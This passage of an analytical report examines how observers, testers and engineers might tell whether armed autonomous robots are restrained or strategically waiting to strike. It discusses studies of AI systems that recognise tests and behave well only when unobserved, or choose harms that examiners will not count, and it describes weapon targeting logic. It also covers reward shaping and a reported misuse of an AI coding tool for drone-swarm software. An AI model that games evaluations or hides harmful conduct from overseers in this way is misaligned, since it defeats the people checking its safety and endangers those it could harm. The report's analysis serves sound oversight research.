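When λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. An armed robot that strikes a person at one clear opportunity in a hundred would then get through 100 tests without a strike 37 per cent of the time. If its strikes cluster, so that a strike in one test is followed by another in the next with probability 0.9, it would get through 90 per cent of the time. Salako and Zhao warn that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

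A flawless test record can even count against a system. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence will eventually lose confidence as flawless tests accumulate. For example, a good system that fails independently once in 10,000 demands has only about one chance in 22,000 of passing 100,000 tests in a row. A bad system that fails on one demand in ten has a 0.9 probability of passing the same tests if its failures cluster so completely that the whole series goes either right or wrong. After a long enough flawless run, the assessor should start to wonder whether the tests have something in common that the field lacks.

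Kovařík and colleagues reach a similar result for an AI that chooses its behaviour. In their example, a coding assistant faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real uses, and its developer releases it only if it passes every test. If the assistant always knows when it is being tested, the developer can learn nothing from a perfect record about whether it is malicious. Someone making a naive safety argument might instead assume that a malicious assistant misbehaves 1 per cent of the time, both in tests and in use. On that assumption, starting from even odds, a perfect record would leave less than one chance in 20,000 that the assistant is malicious.

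Their intermediate case is the closest to an armed machine that waits. The assistant usually can't tell whether it is being tested, but it occasionally sees evidence that could only occur in real use. If such evidence is common enough in real use, the assistant's best policy is to behave well until it appears. Kovařík and colleagues point out that extra tests then make no difference, because the evidence never appears in a test, even though the assistant may never have recognised a test as one. The machine in the wall example waits in the same way, but for a good shot rather than for certainty that it is in the field.

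The reverse can also happen if tests usually contain something that gives them away and real use seldom does. A situation with no sign either way is then the best chance the assistant can expect, so it misbehaves there, and an occasional test with no such sign can catch it.

### What the 2026 theorem proves

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, puts the problem as a theorem about language models, although the proof does not depend on the kind of system. It rests on three assumptions:

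1. The examiner observes the system in only a finite set of situations.
2. Some of the candidate decision rules can respond to signs of a test.
3. At least two candidates behave identically in every tested situation and differently somewhere else.

Under these assumptions, no behavioural test can distinguish those two candidates. If each action is equally likely under both rules in every tested situation, then each possible test record is also equally likely under both. No method of scoring the records can therefore separate the candidates better than chance.

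Anyone who accepts the third assumption has nearly accepted the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit, not as a proof that testing is hopeless. The theorem's relevance to a particular weapon depends on whether such a pair of rules is realistic. At the farm, a pair is easy to find: "never fire on a person" and "never fire on a person before 18:00" produce the same behavior if all the tests take place in the afternoon. Neither rule responds to signs of a test, so the basic result doesn't need the second assumption. That assumption explains why much more testing may still fail to distinguish two rules. An evening test would distinguish the two farm rules, but a machine that responds to signs of a test may behave well in that test too.

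Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated grid in which a program must cross a bridge over lava. The bridge always has guard rails in the 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in the layouts that represent real use. One program avoids the lava everywhere, and another avoids it where there are plenty of rails but takes a risky short cut where there are few. In 100,000 test runs each, they failed 0.009 and 0.008 per cent of the time, a difference well within chance. In the real-use layouts, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.4 per cent, so the second failed in nearly every layout without rails.

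The paper also describes a third program, which gets lost without the rails because it uses them to find its way. The test layouts happened to hide this weakness, which does not come from a second aim. An examiner who saw only those layouts could not tell whether a program got lost or took short cuts when the rails were missing. The danger to people near an armed robot may be the same in both cases, but the remedy would differ.

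### How well current AI models recognise tests

Researchers have measured test recognition mainly in language models. Their results are not evidence about drones, most of which run much simpler software.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and within each family of closed models the newest did best.

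An examiner can't simply enter 0.89 in the formula for the ceiling. The r in that formula is the probability that a robot recognises the tests *and* holds fire because of it, whereas Li and colleagues measured only whether a model could spot a test when asked to. They regard their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, but this assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Their real-use transcripts came from public collections and may not resemble any company's traffic. About 11 per cent of the variation in scores depended on which AI model had written the replies in a transcript, so the judging models were partly detecting one another's style.

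Other work suggests that models' internal activity differs between tests and real use even when no one asks about the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones by reading the internal activity of six open-weight models, with a score above 0.7 for each. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model had remarked so often on being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

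### What tests can still establish

Testing can still reveal faults. If a robot fires on a realistic human figure during a test, the examiner has found a fault, and observational equivalence gives no reason to doubt it. Santos-Grueiro accepts this, and adds that tests can put limits on a system's behaviour within the conditions they cover. If strikes are independent, a robot that would strike at 1 per cent of clear opportunities has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 of them without striking. An examiner who sees no strikes in 300 clear opportunities can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, at least in conditions like those of the test.

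Even a strike during a test can be misleading evidence if the test is unrealistic. A robot that fires at a plywood figure may have correctly identified it as plywood. Li and colleagues suggest that language models may similarly behave *worse* in a simulation because they detect that nothing real is at stake.

Blind, field-like testing tackles the problem at its source, by making test and field hard to tell apart. Santos-Grueiro's paper gives a formula for how much this helps:

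V ≤ √(2I)

V is the most that the probability of any behaviour can differ between a test and the field. I is the amount of information the system's inputs carry about whether it is in a test or in the field. If they carry none, the system must behave the same way in both. Suppose the only clue is a patch of mown grass, which appears in 55 per cent of test scenes and 45 per cent of field scenes. Then I is about 0.005 (in natural units), and the system's probability of striking can differ between test and field by at most 10 percentage points.

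Small clues add up, though, and a machine that combined a hundred independent clues as weak as the grass would guess correctly about 84 per cent of the time. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) raises this as an objection to the common response of testing harder. More varied and hostile tests reveal more faults, but they don't necessarily remove the clues that distinguish them from real use.

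A blind test of the farm robot would have to be hidden from its crew and manufacturer, and undetectable by its software. An inspector could pick a robot at random from a unit's stock, keep the settings it arrived with, and stage an unannounced scene at an ordinary farm. The gun would need inert rounds that the software registers as live, since an empty magazine could reveal the test. The scene would also have to include a clear opportunity, because the inspector would learn nothing if the man never left the wall, however realistic the scene.

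When a test can't be made to resemble the field, it is sometimes possible to do what Kovařík and colleagues suggest and restrict what a deployed system may encounter to the kinds of input the tests covered. For example, a commander could confine a robot that had passed only daytime tests to daytime use. In winter, this restriction would take the robot in the 18:00 example out of use before its order lapsed, but in summer it would not, because it is still light at 18:00.

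Even if a system could not tell tests from real use at all, the tests would not catch everything. Kovařík and colleagues calculate that under this condition, if their coding assistant gained nothing from behaving well, its best policy would be to misbehave about once in 1,000 times. The 1,000 tests would then have about a 63 per cent chance of catching it. If it got through, it would misbehave about ten times in its 10,000 real uses. The tests would therefore catch most such assistants and force the rest to behave well nearly all the time. That may be tolerable for a coding assistant, since programmers can repair ten faulty pieces of code. If each misbehaviour were a strike on a person, a robot that had passed every test would shoot about ten people.

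The examiner must also be able to notice the harm. A system that knows what examiners look for can choose actions that serve its aim but that they will not count as violations. Kovařík and colleagues show that a test then limits only the behaviour it can detect. If the robot at the farm never fired on the man in the open but sent his position to a drone two kilometres away, an examiner who counted only the robot's own shots would record that it had held fire.

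## Which behaviours in the field count as evidence?

A man sheltering from an armed robot behind a farm wall can't set up situations to test it. He can only watch what it does, and an enemy platoon with binoculars or an analyst with a video of the encounter is not much better placed. They can all judge a behaviour by asking what a robot that was waiting strategically would give up by doing the same thing. If it would give up nothing, the behaviour is not evidence of restraint, however reassuring it looks.

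### Signals, indices and costs

Governments also claim peaceful intentions that they may not have, so scholars of diplomacy have studied much the same problem. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, an account of his work, an actor can send signals with little effort, while indices are too hard to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. A message from a robot's loudspeaker is a signal. A gun mount that cannot turn left is an index, but only of the threat to people on its left.

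A signal can be believable if it is costly enough. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that states can make their commitments credible by tying their own hands. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes this from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty they will suffer later if they break their word, such as anger among voters. They sink costs when they pay at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops. The political scientist Slantchev argues that military moves do both.

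Much of this work is about threats, in which a government accepts losses or risks to prove that it is willing to fight. The man at the farm needs proof that the robot is unwilling to fight. A robot that crosses an open field under shellfire to reach him has taken a considerable risk, but it has also brought its gun closer. The evidence that matters to him is the robot giving up its ability to shoot later. Yarhi-Milo describes a similar idea about states, that a government which cuts its own forces gives credible evidence of its intentions because it is then less able to fight.

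In the earlier example of the wall, waiting was worth 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. Suppose the man is more likely to come out if the robot lowers its barrel, with a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.7. Raising the barrel again takes a second or two, which cuts the chance of a hit from 0.9 to 0.88. Waiting is now worth 0.8 × 0.88, or about 0.70, so a waiting robot gains by lowering its barrel.

Suppose instead that the robot drops its ammunition belt, and reloading takes so long that its chance of hitting the man falls to 0.2. Even if he were certain to come out, waiting would be worth only 0.2, less than the 0.4 the robot could have had by firing at him over the wall. A robot that was waiting to shoot him with that gun would not drop the belt.

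Designers can program the robot in advance to lower its barrel, just as they can program the 30-metre rule. Designers who want a restrained robot may add the same gesture for honest reasons, so the man can't tell which kind of designer he is dealing with.

### Reassurance that costs little or nothing

Silence is about the weakest cue for telling restraint from strategic waiting, since a parked electric robot is quiet whatever it is going to do next. Holding fire for a long time at bad range is no better, because a robot waiting for a better shot would not have fired either.

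Spoken and written assurances can be true and still prove little. In 2026, operators from Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps sent a remote-controlled ground robot to fetch Antonina Horuzha, a 77-year-old woman trying to leave the ruined town of Lyman. Wilkins (2026), in *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot*, reports that they attached a scrap of blanket with the words "grandma, sit down" to show her that the robot was friendly. The robot did carry her out, but anyone could have written the message, so it could not by itself have shown her who had sent the robot.

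Words alone can sometimes be informative, though. Trager (2024) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that even "costless" threats between states can carry information, because a threat may damage the wider relationship, which gives a state a reason not to make threats it doesn't mean. An assurance could work similarly if the sender will need people to believe the next one.

Ukraine may have a reason to make its robots spare soldiers who surrender. It runs a programme called "I Want to Live", which promises Russian soldiers who surrender treatment in line with the Geneva Convention, according to Antena 3's *„Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre”*, a Romanian summary of a Business Insider article. If its robots shot men who had given up, fewer would surrender to the next robot. Legal rules on false promises of safety may give Ukraine another reason not to lie. A soldier facing a robot would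 still have to know whose it was, and whether its operators cared about keeping other soldiers' trust.

### Behaviour that a waiting robot can less easily afford

Letting a clear opportunity to fire pass is the best single cue of restraint, because the robot gives up the shot. But an observer may not know what the robot would count as a clear opportunity.

A robot that leaves also seems to give up its chance to fire, but only if it stays away. In December 2025, Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade said that a ground robot with a heavy machine gun had held a position against Russian attacks for 45 days. Soha's *Ukraine tung vũ khí đáng sợ*, a Vietnamese summary of a Forbes article, adds that the robot went back every 48 hours to recharge and reload. Amir's *'Not 300 but almost'* (2026) describes this as holding the line "two days at a time". On that schedule, the robot would have left about 22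 times, and a Russian soldier who mistook any of those departures for a retreat would have faced it again after it had recharged and reloaded.

A hidden robot that drives into view gives up surprise. Soha mentions a video of a Ukrainian robot aiming at a Russian troop carrier whose crew apparently didn't know it was there. A robot with that advantage would lose a lot by showing itself. But a robot may also leave cover because something is blocking its line of fire.

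A robot making its weapon visibly safe is the nearest equivalent to a government cutting its forces. At 80 metres the man may be able to see an ammunition belt fall, but not whether a round is still in the chamber. The robot may also have a second weapon or be working with a drone.

If a robot calls a human who answers questions, which a recording cannot do, the call shows that someone is supervising the encounter, but not what that person wants. If the robot was holding fire only because it lacked an operator's approval, the call could lead it to fire.

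A soldier who holds fire while someone shoots at him risks his life, so most observers would take that as strong evidence of restraint. A machine risks much less by holding fire. Oleg Fedorishin, head of research at DevDroid, a Ukrainian company that makes several of these robots, told Business Insider that if a surrendering soldier attacks one of them, he "destroys some metal and that's it". Soha gives the price of a DevDroid robot as 26,000 to 29,000 dollars. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones repelled the assault, but judges that the defeat won't matter much because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

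A robot waiting to take a shot itself should take even a poor one before it is destroyed, because it can't fire afterwards. Holding fire under attack is therefore evidence of restraint, and the reason is the lost chance to shoot rather than the loss of the hardware. This evidence is much weaker if the robot is there to draw fire so that other weapons can find the people shooting at it.

### Behaviour that looks like waiting

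A robot that is waiting strategically gives up nothing by moving to a better angle, hiding, tracking a person as the range closes or holding fire while a group gathers, because each of these improves its later shot. These behaviours are evidence of strategic waiting only if a restrained robot would seldom do the same, and often it would.

A video that appeared in January 2026 shows three Russian soldiers leaving a building with their arms raised and surrendering to a DevDroid robot armed with a machine gun. Tangermann (2026) notes in *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot* that a separate drone also seemed to be trained on the men. The machines were being used to guard prisoners, but out of context, a gun and a camera following three people across open ground would look like preparation for a strike. People steer robots like this one remotely, so the video can show what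 guarding looks like but not how an autonomous robot would have behaved.

Hiding is just as ambiguous. Any robot on that front has reason to hide from drones, whatever its rule about people. Robots that turn up unexpectedly may not be there to kill. Ukraine says it captured more than 250 Russian soldiers in an operation code-named Vivaldi. According to Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026), the army set down remote-controlled ground robots behind Russian lines during the operation. A Russian soldier who found one behind him could reasonably have expected to be shot.

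A robot may change its angle to get a better shot or to see whether the man is holding a rifle or a spade. If it holds fire while people gather, it may be waiting to hit several at once, or it may be following a rule that protects bystanders who have walked into its line of fire. Its behaviour after the bystanders leave can help distinguish these two explanations. A robot that was protecting them may then fire on the man who remains, whereas one that was waiting for a group has missed its best chance to hit several people.

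| What the observer sees | Innocent reading | Hostile reading | Cost to a waiting robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Standing guard, or switched off | Ambush | None |
| Lowered barrel | A rule against aiming at people | Drawing him out of cover | A second or two |
| Spoken or written assurance | It is true | Bait | Little now, perhaps trust later |
| Long hold at bad range | A rule against firing on people | Waiting for a better shot | None |
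| Clear opportunity passes | A rule protects him | Waiting for a bigger group or another target | The shot |
| Leaving | The encounter is over, or the battery is low | Reloading, or setting an ambush elsewhere | The shot, unless it comes back |
| Giving up cover | Showing itself to accept a surrender | Clearing its line of fire | Surprise |
| Making the gun visibly safe | It will not fire | Another weapon has the target | Time to reload |
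| Calling a human | Someone will take the surrender | Someone will approve the strike | A short delay |
| Holding fire under attack | The rule holds even if the robot is lost | Drawing fire for other weapons | Its later shot, if it is destroyed |
| Moving to a better angle | A clearer picture | A clearer shot | None |
| Hiding | Protection from drones | Ambush | None |
| Tracking as the range closes | Guarding a prisoner | Waiting for the right distance | None |
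| Holding while a group gathers | Bystanders are in the way | More people to hit | The risk that they scatter |

An observer's position affects how much of the table he can use. The man at the farm can see the barrel and hear the loudspeaker but may not see a drone two kilometres away. An enemy unit that meets the same type of robot for weeks can learn its routine, including how often it returns to recharge.

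A remote analyst can replay the footage, but often has only what one side chose to publish. DevDroid shared the January video itself. Fedorishin says there have been other surrenders, but that Ukrainian units don't give the company full operational details. An army has little reason to publish a video of its robot shooting a man who was trying to surrender, so the analyst can't work out from published surrenders how often robots hold fire.

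### How people read robots in experiments

Researchers have studied how people judge a robot's movement, manner and stated purpose. Some of the robots carried weapons, usually non-lethal. None of the experiments described here asked people to tell restraint from strategic waiting.

Most research on robot movement assumes that the designer wants people to understand the robot. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023) reviews this research for robot arms, humanoids and mobile robots, including drones that fly in a pattern to indicate where they are going. In a small study, *Drone Communication with Naive Humans*, most of the 21 participants could recognise a drone's intent from movements designed to convey it. This is encouraging for rescue drones, but the study doesn't show how well people would read an ambush drone, whose builder would want them to misread it.

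People can also see a threat in movement that isn't threatening. *Safe Spot* (2024) tested how safe people felt around a four-legged robot with dominant and submissive postures. Participants who had previously met such a robot in person rated its safety slightly lower (3.3) than those who had only seen videos (3.5). Sudden or inconsistent movement bothered several participants, and one said that a robot that sometimes kept walking and sometimes stopped might scare people because it seemed unpredictable. An armed robot that stops and starts because its target match keeps crossing a threshold could similarly frighten people, even though its default hold is not a plan to attack.

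Researchers can't put people in real danger in a laboratory, which limits what they can learn there about fear. For *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025), 21 people watched a Boston Dynamics robot dog take a screwdriver off a board, walk towards them and drop it about a metre away. In the slow condition, the robot walked at half a metre per second. It avoided obstacles, a timer would stop it if it walked for too long, and the researchers kept an emergency stop button ready.

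Wording strongly affects how people judge a robot, even though the robot's owner can easily change it. Inbar and Meyer (2022) showed 99 people pictures of a muscular metal robot checking visitors at the door of an office building. Each person saw eight scenes, in which the robot spoke politely or impolitely to visitors who differed in age and sex. On a five-point scale, the polite robot scored 3.31 for intimidation and the impolite one 4.27. Participants also rated the polite robot as fairer (3.2 against 2.41), although both did the same job. In a second study, 118 people rated how polite possible requests sounded. "Would you mind letting me inspect your bag?" scored 4.62 after "Hello" and 2.52 after "Stop". Later experiments found no difference between reactions to robot guards and to human ones.

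Describing the robot's purpose can have a similar effect. *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2022) reports that 340 people trusted a security robot more when researchers described it as benevolent than when they described it as protecting itself. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), 320 people watched a video of a robot guard that used a non-lethal device on one of three visitors. Its stated intent changed how trustworthy they thought it was, and its reliability also affected their trust.

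Trust in a robot also depends on who is watching. Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019), in *Trusting Robocop*, showed 200 people a two-minute video of a guard robot that let two men through a checkpoint. A third man looked confused and kept trying to scan his badge. The robot gave him a final warning and then shone a powerful strobe light at him. The video was designed to leave it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault. Women reported trusting the robot more than men did.

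The studies closest to an armed encounter put people in a virtual market. HDIAC's *Robot Peacekeepers* describes a project in which participants shopped at 18 stalls while armed robots approached and demanded personal items. The project had 153 participants in the first year and 140 in the later ones, and the researchers varied what the robots said, carried and looked like. *ODU Researcher Explores our Trust of Robots* (Cawley, 2018) reports that some robots had a weapon such as an M-16 rifle. Most participants took longer to decide whether to comply when the robot had a lethal weapon in reserve or was on an offensive patrol. The researchers measured obedience and trust, so the results don't show whether anyone could have predicted when a robot would shoot.

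Repeated honesty can make people too willing to believe a signal that is easy to fake. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and Lee, 2022) reports an experiment in which 60 people each crossed a virtual road 50 times in front of an automated car. The car had an external display to help pedestrians anticipate what it would do. The first time the display failed, 35 per cent of the participants in two of the groups walked onto the road. A soldier who has heard a robot's assurance many times and always found it true could make the same mistake.

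### Three encounters at the farm

Suppose the robot stops at 80 metres, lowers its barrel and plays a recorded message telling the man that he is safe. He stays behind the wall, and after ten minutes nothing has changed. Inbar and Meyer's participants would probably have found this robot less intimidating than one that shouted orders. But a robot that was only waiting to fire could have done all of this without reducing its chance of hitting him, and might even have improved it. The man can rule out a working robot that is set to fire at any person it has some chance of hitting, but he has learned almost nothing about what this one will do if he stands up.

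In a less friendly version, there is no message, and the robot's gun follows the man as he walks into the yard with his hands up. The robot then rolls a few metres sideways, to where a trailer no longer blocks its view. The man stands in the open for a minute, 30 metres from the robot. Two more men come out and stand beside him, and the gun moves slowly across all three. A voice asks whether anyone is hurt and, after a pause for an answer, tells them which track to follow.

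This is better evidence of restraint, although it looks much worse. The robot had a clear shot at one man and then at three standing together, so it was probably not waiting for either. The conversation shows that a person is in contact, but it doesn't prove that the gun works. Tracking and moving sideways are both consistent with guarding prisoners. The men can conclude that the robot will probably not fire while they obey, but not that it would hold fire if one of them ran or reached for a rifle.

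In the last version, just as the man steps into the open, the robot turns round and drives out of sight behind the barn. If it began to turn while he was still behind the wall, it never passed up a clear shot, though he may feel that it spared him. It may have left because its battery was low, or because the far side of the barn overlooks the only road out. An analyst with a drone overhead could see whether it drives on to a charging point or stops with its gun facing the road. The man can't see either, so he would be unwise to take the road just because the robot left. If it had watched him in the open for half a minute before turning, he would have some reason to believe in its restraint, but nearly all of that reason would come from the half minute rather than the departure.

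## What can the machine's design, code and records show?

An engineer who captured the robot behind the barn could look for why it left, which the man never saw. If it left to recharge, its software probably compares the battery level with a minimum. If it left to cover the road, its memory may hold a firing position with the road marked as the sector to watch. How much she can find depends on where the rule for holding fire is located.

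### Orders, code and weights

Some waiting rules exist only in a person's orders. An officer might radio the robot's crew to let the first men past and fire on the group behind them, so the crew keeps the gun locked until that group arrives. The robot's memory may show when the crew unlocked the gun, but not why they waited. There is more evidence when the crew turns the orders into a mission file, which may list coordinates, a start time and the types of target the robot is allowed to attack.

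Other waiting rules are part of the mission software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then translate it into machine instructions for the robot's processor. An engineer with a captured robot usually has only these instructions, but she can reconstruct an approximate version of the source code by decompiling them. The decompiled code would still include an instruction that compares the distance with 30 metres, but not the programmers' comments. To learn why the designer chose that distance, she would need the design documents or the designer.

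A delay written into the code may also be there to give people time to react. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, propose a ban on autonomous weapons that would exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells. Where a human has time to react, such a defence should hold fire until "imperative safety reasons" force it to respond automatically. In code, this could be a countdown followed by a launch, and a programmer could write an ambush the same way. The engineer would have to check whether the countdown measures the time left before a shell lands or, as it might in an ambush, the time until the target reaches open ground.

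A learned policy consists of weights, often millions of numbers that together turn sensor readings into an action. It contains no instruction to wait, so the engineer won't find one even by copying every weight.

One recent project used a learned component to choose between attacking and holding. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a group of developers, probably Russian freelancers, who used the company's Claude Code tool to write software for a swarm of exploding drones. A small language model on board each drone was to decide whether to attack, observe or return to base. The model could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. The developers tested the software in simulation and loaded some code onto real circuit boards, which is far from operating a swarm in combat. They claimed funding from Russian defence bodies,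 but The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) notes that Anthropic could not verify this.

If such a drone observed a man when it could have attacked him, an engineer might find where the program receives the language model's answer. She could also read any instructions the developers had written for the model. Neither would necessarily show why the model had answered "observe".

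### Checks that can block a shot

The best-known design for a written limit is the ethical governor, which the American roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues described in 2009. The rest of the weapon's software proposes a strike, and the governor compares the proposal with a list of constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. In outline, its test is:

permission to fire = (the strike breaks no prohibition) and (at least one obligation calls for it)

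If either part is false, the governor blocks the strike.

Suppose the farm robot has a governor that forbids firing into the graveyard next door. The man with the rifle walks through the graveyard for 20 seconds. Once a second, the targeting software proposes a strike and the governor blocks it, while the gun keeps tracking him. When he leaves the graveyard, the robot fires. The code contains a prohibition tied to a place, and the memory may contain 20 blocked proposals, although an onlooker would probably call this an ambush. Those proposals also show that the targeting software was not waiting for a better shot, because then it would have proposed nothing until the man was leaving.

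Conversely, if the man stands in plain view, the target match is high and the governor has received no proposal, then something earlier in the chain caused the hold, and the governor's constraints, however good, played no part in it.

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two researchers in Australia, have argued for a more modest design, a "minimally just" weapon. It would recognise a few things that are clearly protected, such as a Red Cross emblem or a person surrendering, and call off the attack, without trying to weigh every legal question. An inspector can verify a short list more easily than a long one, and engineers could add such a check to many existing weapons. But the list would not protect a farmer whom the software mistakes for a soldier. A weapon with this check could also be programmed to wait for a better shot. A robot could let a man approach to 30 metres, look for a white flag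 and shoot if it saw none. Finding the check in its code would prove that the robot can hold fire for a white flag, but not that it held fire at 80 metres for that reason.

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, objects that Arkin's governor slows the weapon down and depends on people to adjust it. He also argues that its constraints could block so many lawful strikes that the weapon becomes useless. In his alternative, the weapon generates a "codified key" each time it senses a target. This time-stamped record includes the target's identity, behaviour and status, and the weapon's remaining fuel and ammunition. Each key triggers one of 14 switching rules.

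Under rule 8, if a person has complied with a demand to surrender, the weapon tracks him continuously but does not attack. Under rule 9, which Musandu calls the "Gotcha" rule, the weapon identifies a target as hostile by observation and then attacks. In both cases, anyone watching from the farmhouse would see a camera and perhaps a gun following a man. The software has a separate rule for each case, and each key should show whether the weapon had classed the man as surrendered.

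The keys also show a third possibility, a conflict between rules. If a man has his hands up but a rifle slung across his chest, his key might trigger both the surrender rule and an attack rule. Musandu calls this a key clash, and the weapon then waits for another key. This is a default hold because a contradiction in the software is what keeps the weapon from firing at that moment.

Rule 8 is clearly worded, but the protection it gives depends on how the software handles the next key. Suppose keys arrive once a second and the camera recognises the surrender 99 times in 100. If its errors are independent, the chance that it recognises the surrender every time for a full minute is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent. A missed reading wouldn't necessarily cause a shot, because another rule would still have to allow one, but an inspector should look for a line of code that keeps a man's surrendered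 status until he does something hostile. Musandu's paper contains no source code, so this detail would be up to whoever built the weapon.

Musandu argues that outsiders can establish whether a weapon complies with the law only by capturing it, taking it apart, decompiling its code and running it. In the summer of 2026, Ukrainian investigators did part of this.

### What investigators read in Zaporizhzhia

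On 6 July 2026, about six small fixed-wing drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Their Russian operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation. One failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries.

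Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports three deaths that experts believe were the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence. The drones carried video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting. Inside, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its data was not encrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images the drone navigated by and the code that specified what it had been trained to attack. They concluded that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and that the drone picks the exact target as it approaches, in this case probably the propane tanks.

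The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody steered the drone in its last seconds. By itself it doesn't show that the drone chose its own target, because an operator could have marked a particular tank before launch. The target code makes that less likely, since a drone with a fixed aim point would have less need to recognise types of object. The case for autonomy therefore depends heavily on the software.

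All of this comes from one side in the war, and the reporters saw only part of it. Ukrainian officials showed them the wreckage of two drones, each containing the same type of module, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that readable modules came from this attack and from intact test drones. Hindustan Times notes that a drone whose operator picks the target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that picks its own, so the software in one wreck is only indirect evidence about another.

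A list of the targets a drone is trained to recognize shows what it would attack but not when it would hold back. The list doesn't show how sure the software must be before the drone dives at a tank, whether a person standing beside the tank makes any difference, or what the drone does if it finds no tank. Those rules would be in other parts of the program, and the published accounts describe only the terrain images and the target types.

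Software can also include an object type so that the drone does *not* attack it. The swarm software's developers trained its classifier to sort targets into "enemy" and "friendly", and put Russian systems on the friendly list. An engineer who finds the word "person" in a drone's memory therefore can't tell whether it marks people as targets or excludes them until she finds the rule that uses it.

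Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If a drone passed over a covered tank because its target match was too low, that would be a default hold. Investigators could not infer from it whether the drone had a rule to spare the people nearby.

Wreckage is also a biased sample for studying held fire, because it comes from drones that struck, crashed or failed to explode. A drone that held fire and flew home would leave no wreckage for investigators to examine.

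### Delay that nobody wrote

A machine can learn to delay from how its developers score it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for the results and adjusts its weights to make higher-scoring actions more likely. Developers write the scoring rule but don't directly program the resulting behaviour.

Take again the case in which the man with the rifle hesitates and has only a 60 per cent chance of coming closer. Firing at 80 metres gives a 60 per cent chance of a hit, and waiting for the 90 per cent shot at 30 metres gives 54 per cent. If a hit scores 1 and a miss costs nothing, training therefore favours firing at once. Now suppose the developers want to save ammunition and subtract a cost, c, for each miss:

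fire now: 0.6 − 0.4c

wait: 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.1c) = 0.54 − 0.06c

Waiting becomes the better choice once c, the penalty for a miss as a fraction of the reward for a hit, exceeds about 0.18. At c = 0.5, firing now is worth 0.40 and waiting is worth 0.51. The developers wanted fewer wasted rounds, but the penalty also makes the robot let people come closer before it shoots them.

The same penalty for a miss can make the robot hold fire in a way that looks like mercy. If the man is about to escape and a last shot has a 30 per cent chance of hitting him, that shot is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05, so the robot lets him go. An observer who expected a waiting robot to take any shot before time ran out would mistake this for restraint, but the robot would shoot the man if he turned round and walked towards it.

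The scoring rule is one of the most informative things an inspector could ask for, but developers normally keep it on their own computers, not on the robot. It also shows only what the developers rewarded. Training can produce habits that the scoring rule didn't require, as it did in the lava grid program that lost its way without guard rails.

*Supervised Machine Learning for Effective Missile Launch* (2022) describes air-combat models that estimate the most effective moment to launch a missile at an aircraft the pilot cannot see. Most of the missiles missed in the simulations that supplied the data. A model trained on such data can learn to hold fire simply because most of its examples are misses. If 90 shots in 100 miss, a model that always predicts a miss is right 90 per cent of the time, and a weapon that used it and fired only on a predicted hit would never fire. The researchers took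 steps to correct the imbalance, but they had not tested their method in more realistic simulations.

In *BVR Gym* (2024), a simulated aircraft learns to fight an opponent beyond visual range, with two missiles on each side. The timing of each shot is set by a written rule and isn't learned. The rule launches a missile as soon as the launch conditions are met, because a launch takes up two to four minutes of simulated time and a missile fired out of range is wasted. Early in training, the aircraft never flew close enough to fire. Later it began to launch its first missile, and later still its second.

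So even with a written launch rule, the timing of a shot can depend on the learned part of the system, which decides where to fly. An engineer who read only the launch rule would correctly conclude that the aircraft fires as soon as it can, but she might miss that the learned part controls when it can. The two papers make learned delay in a real weapon plausible, but neither reports a program that learned to hold back a shot it could have taken.

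### Looking inside a learned policy

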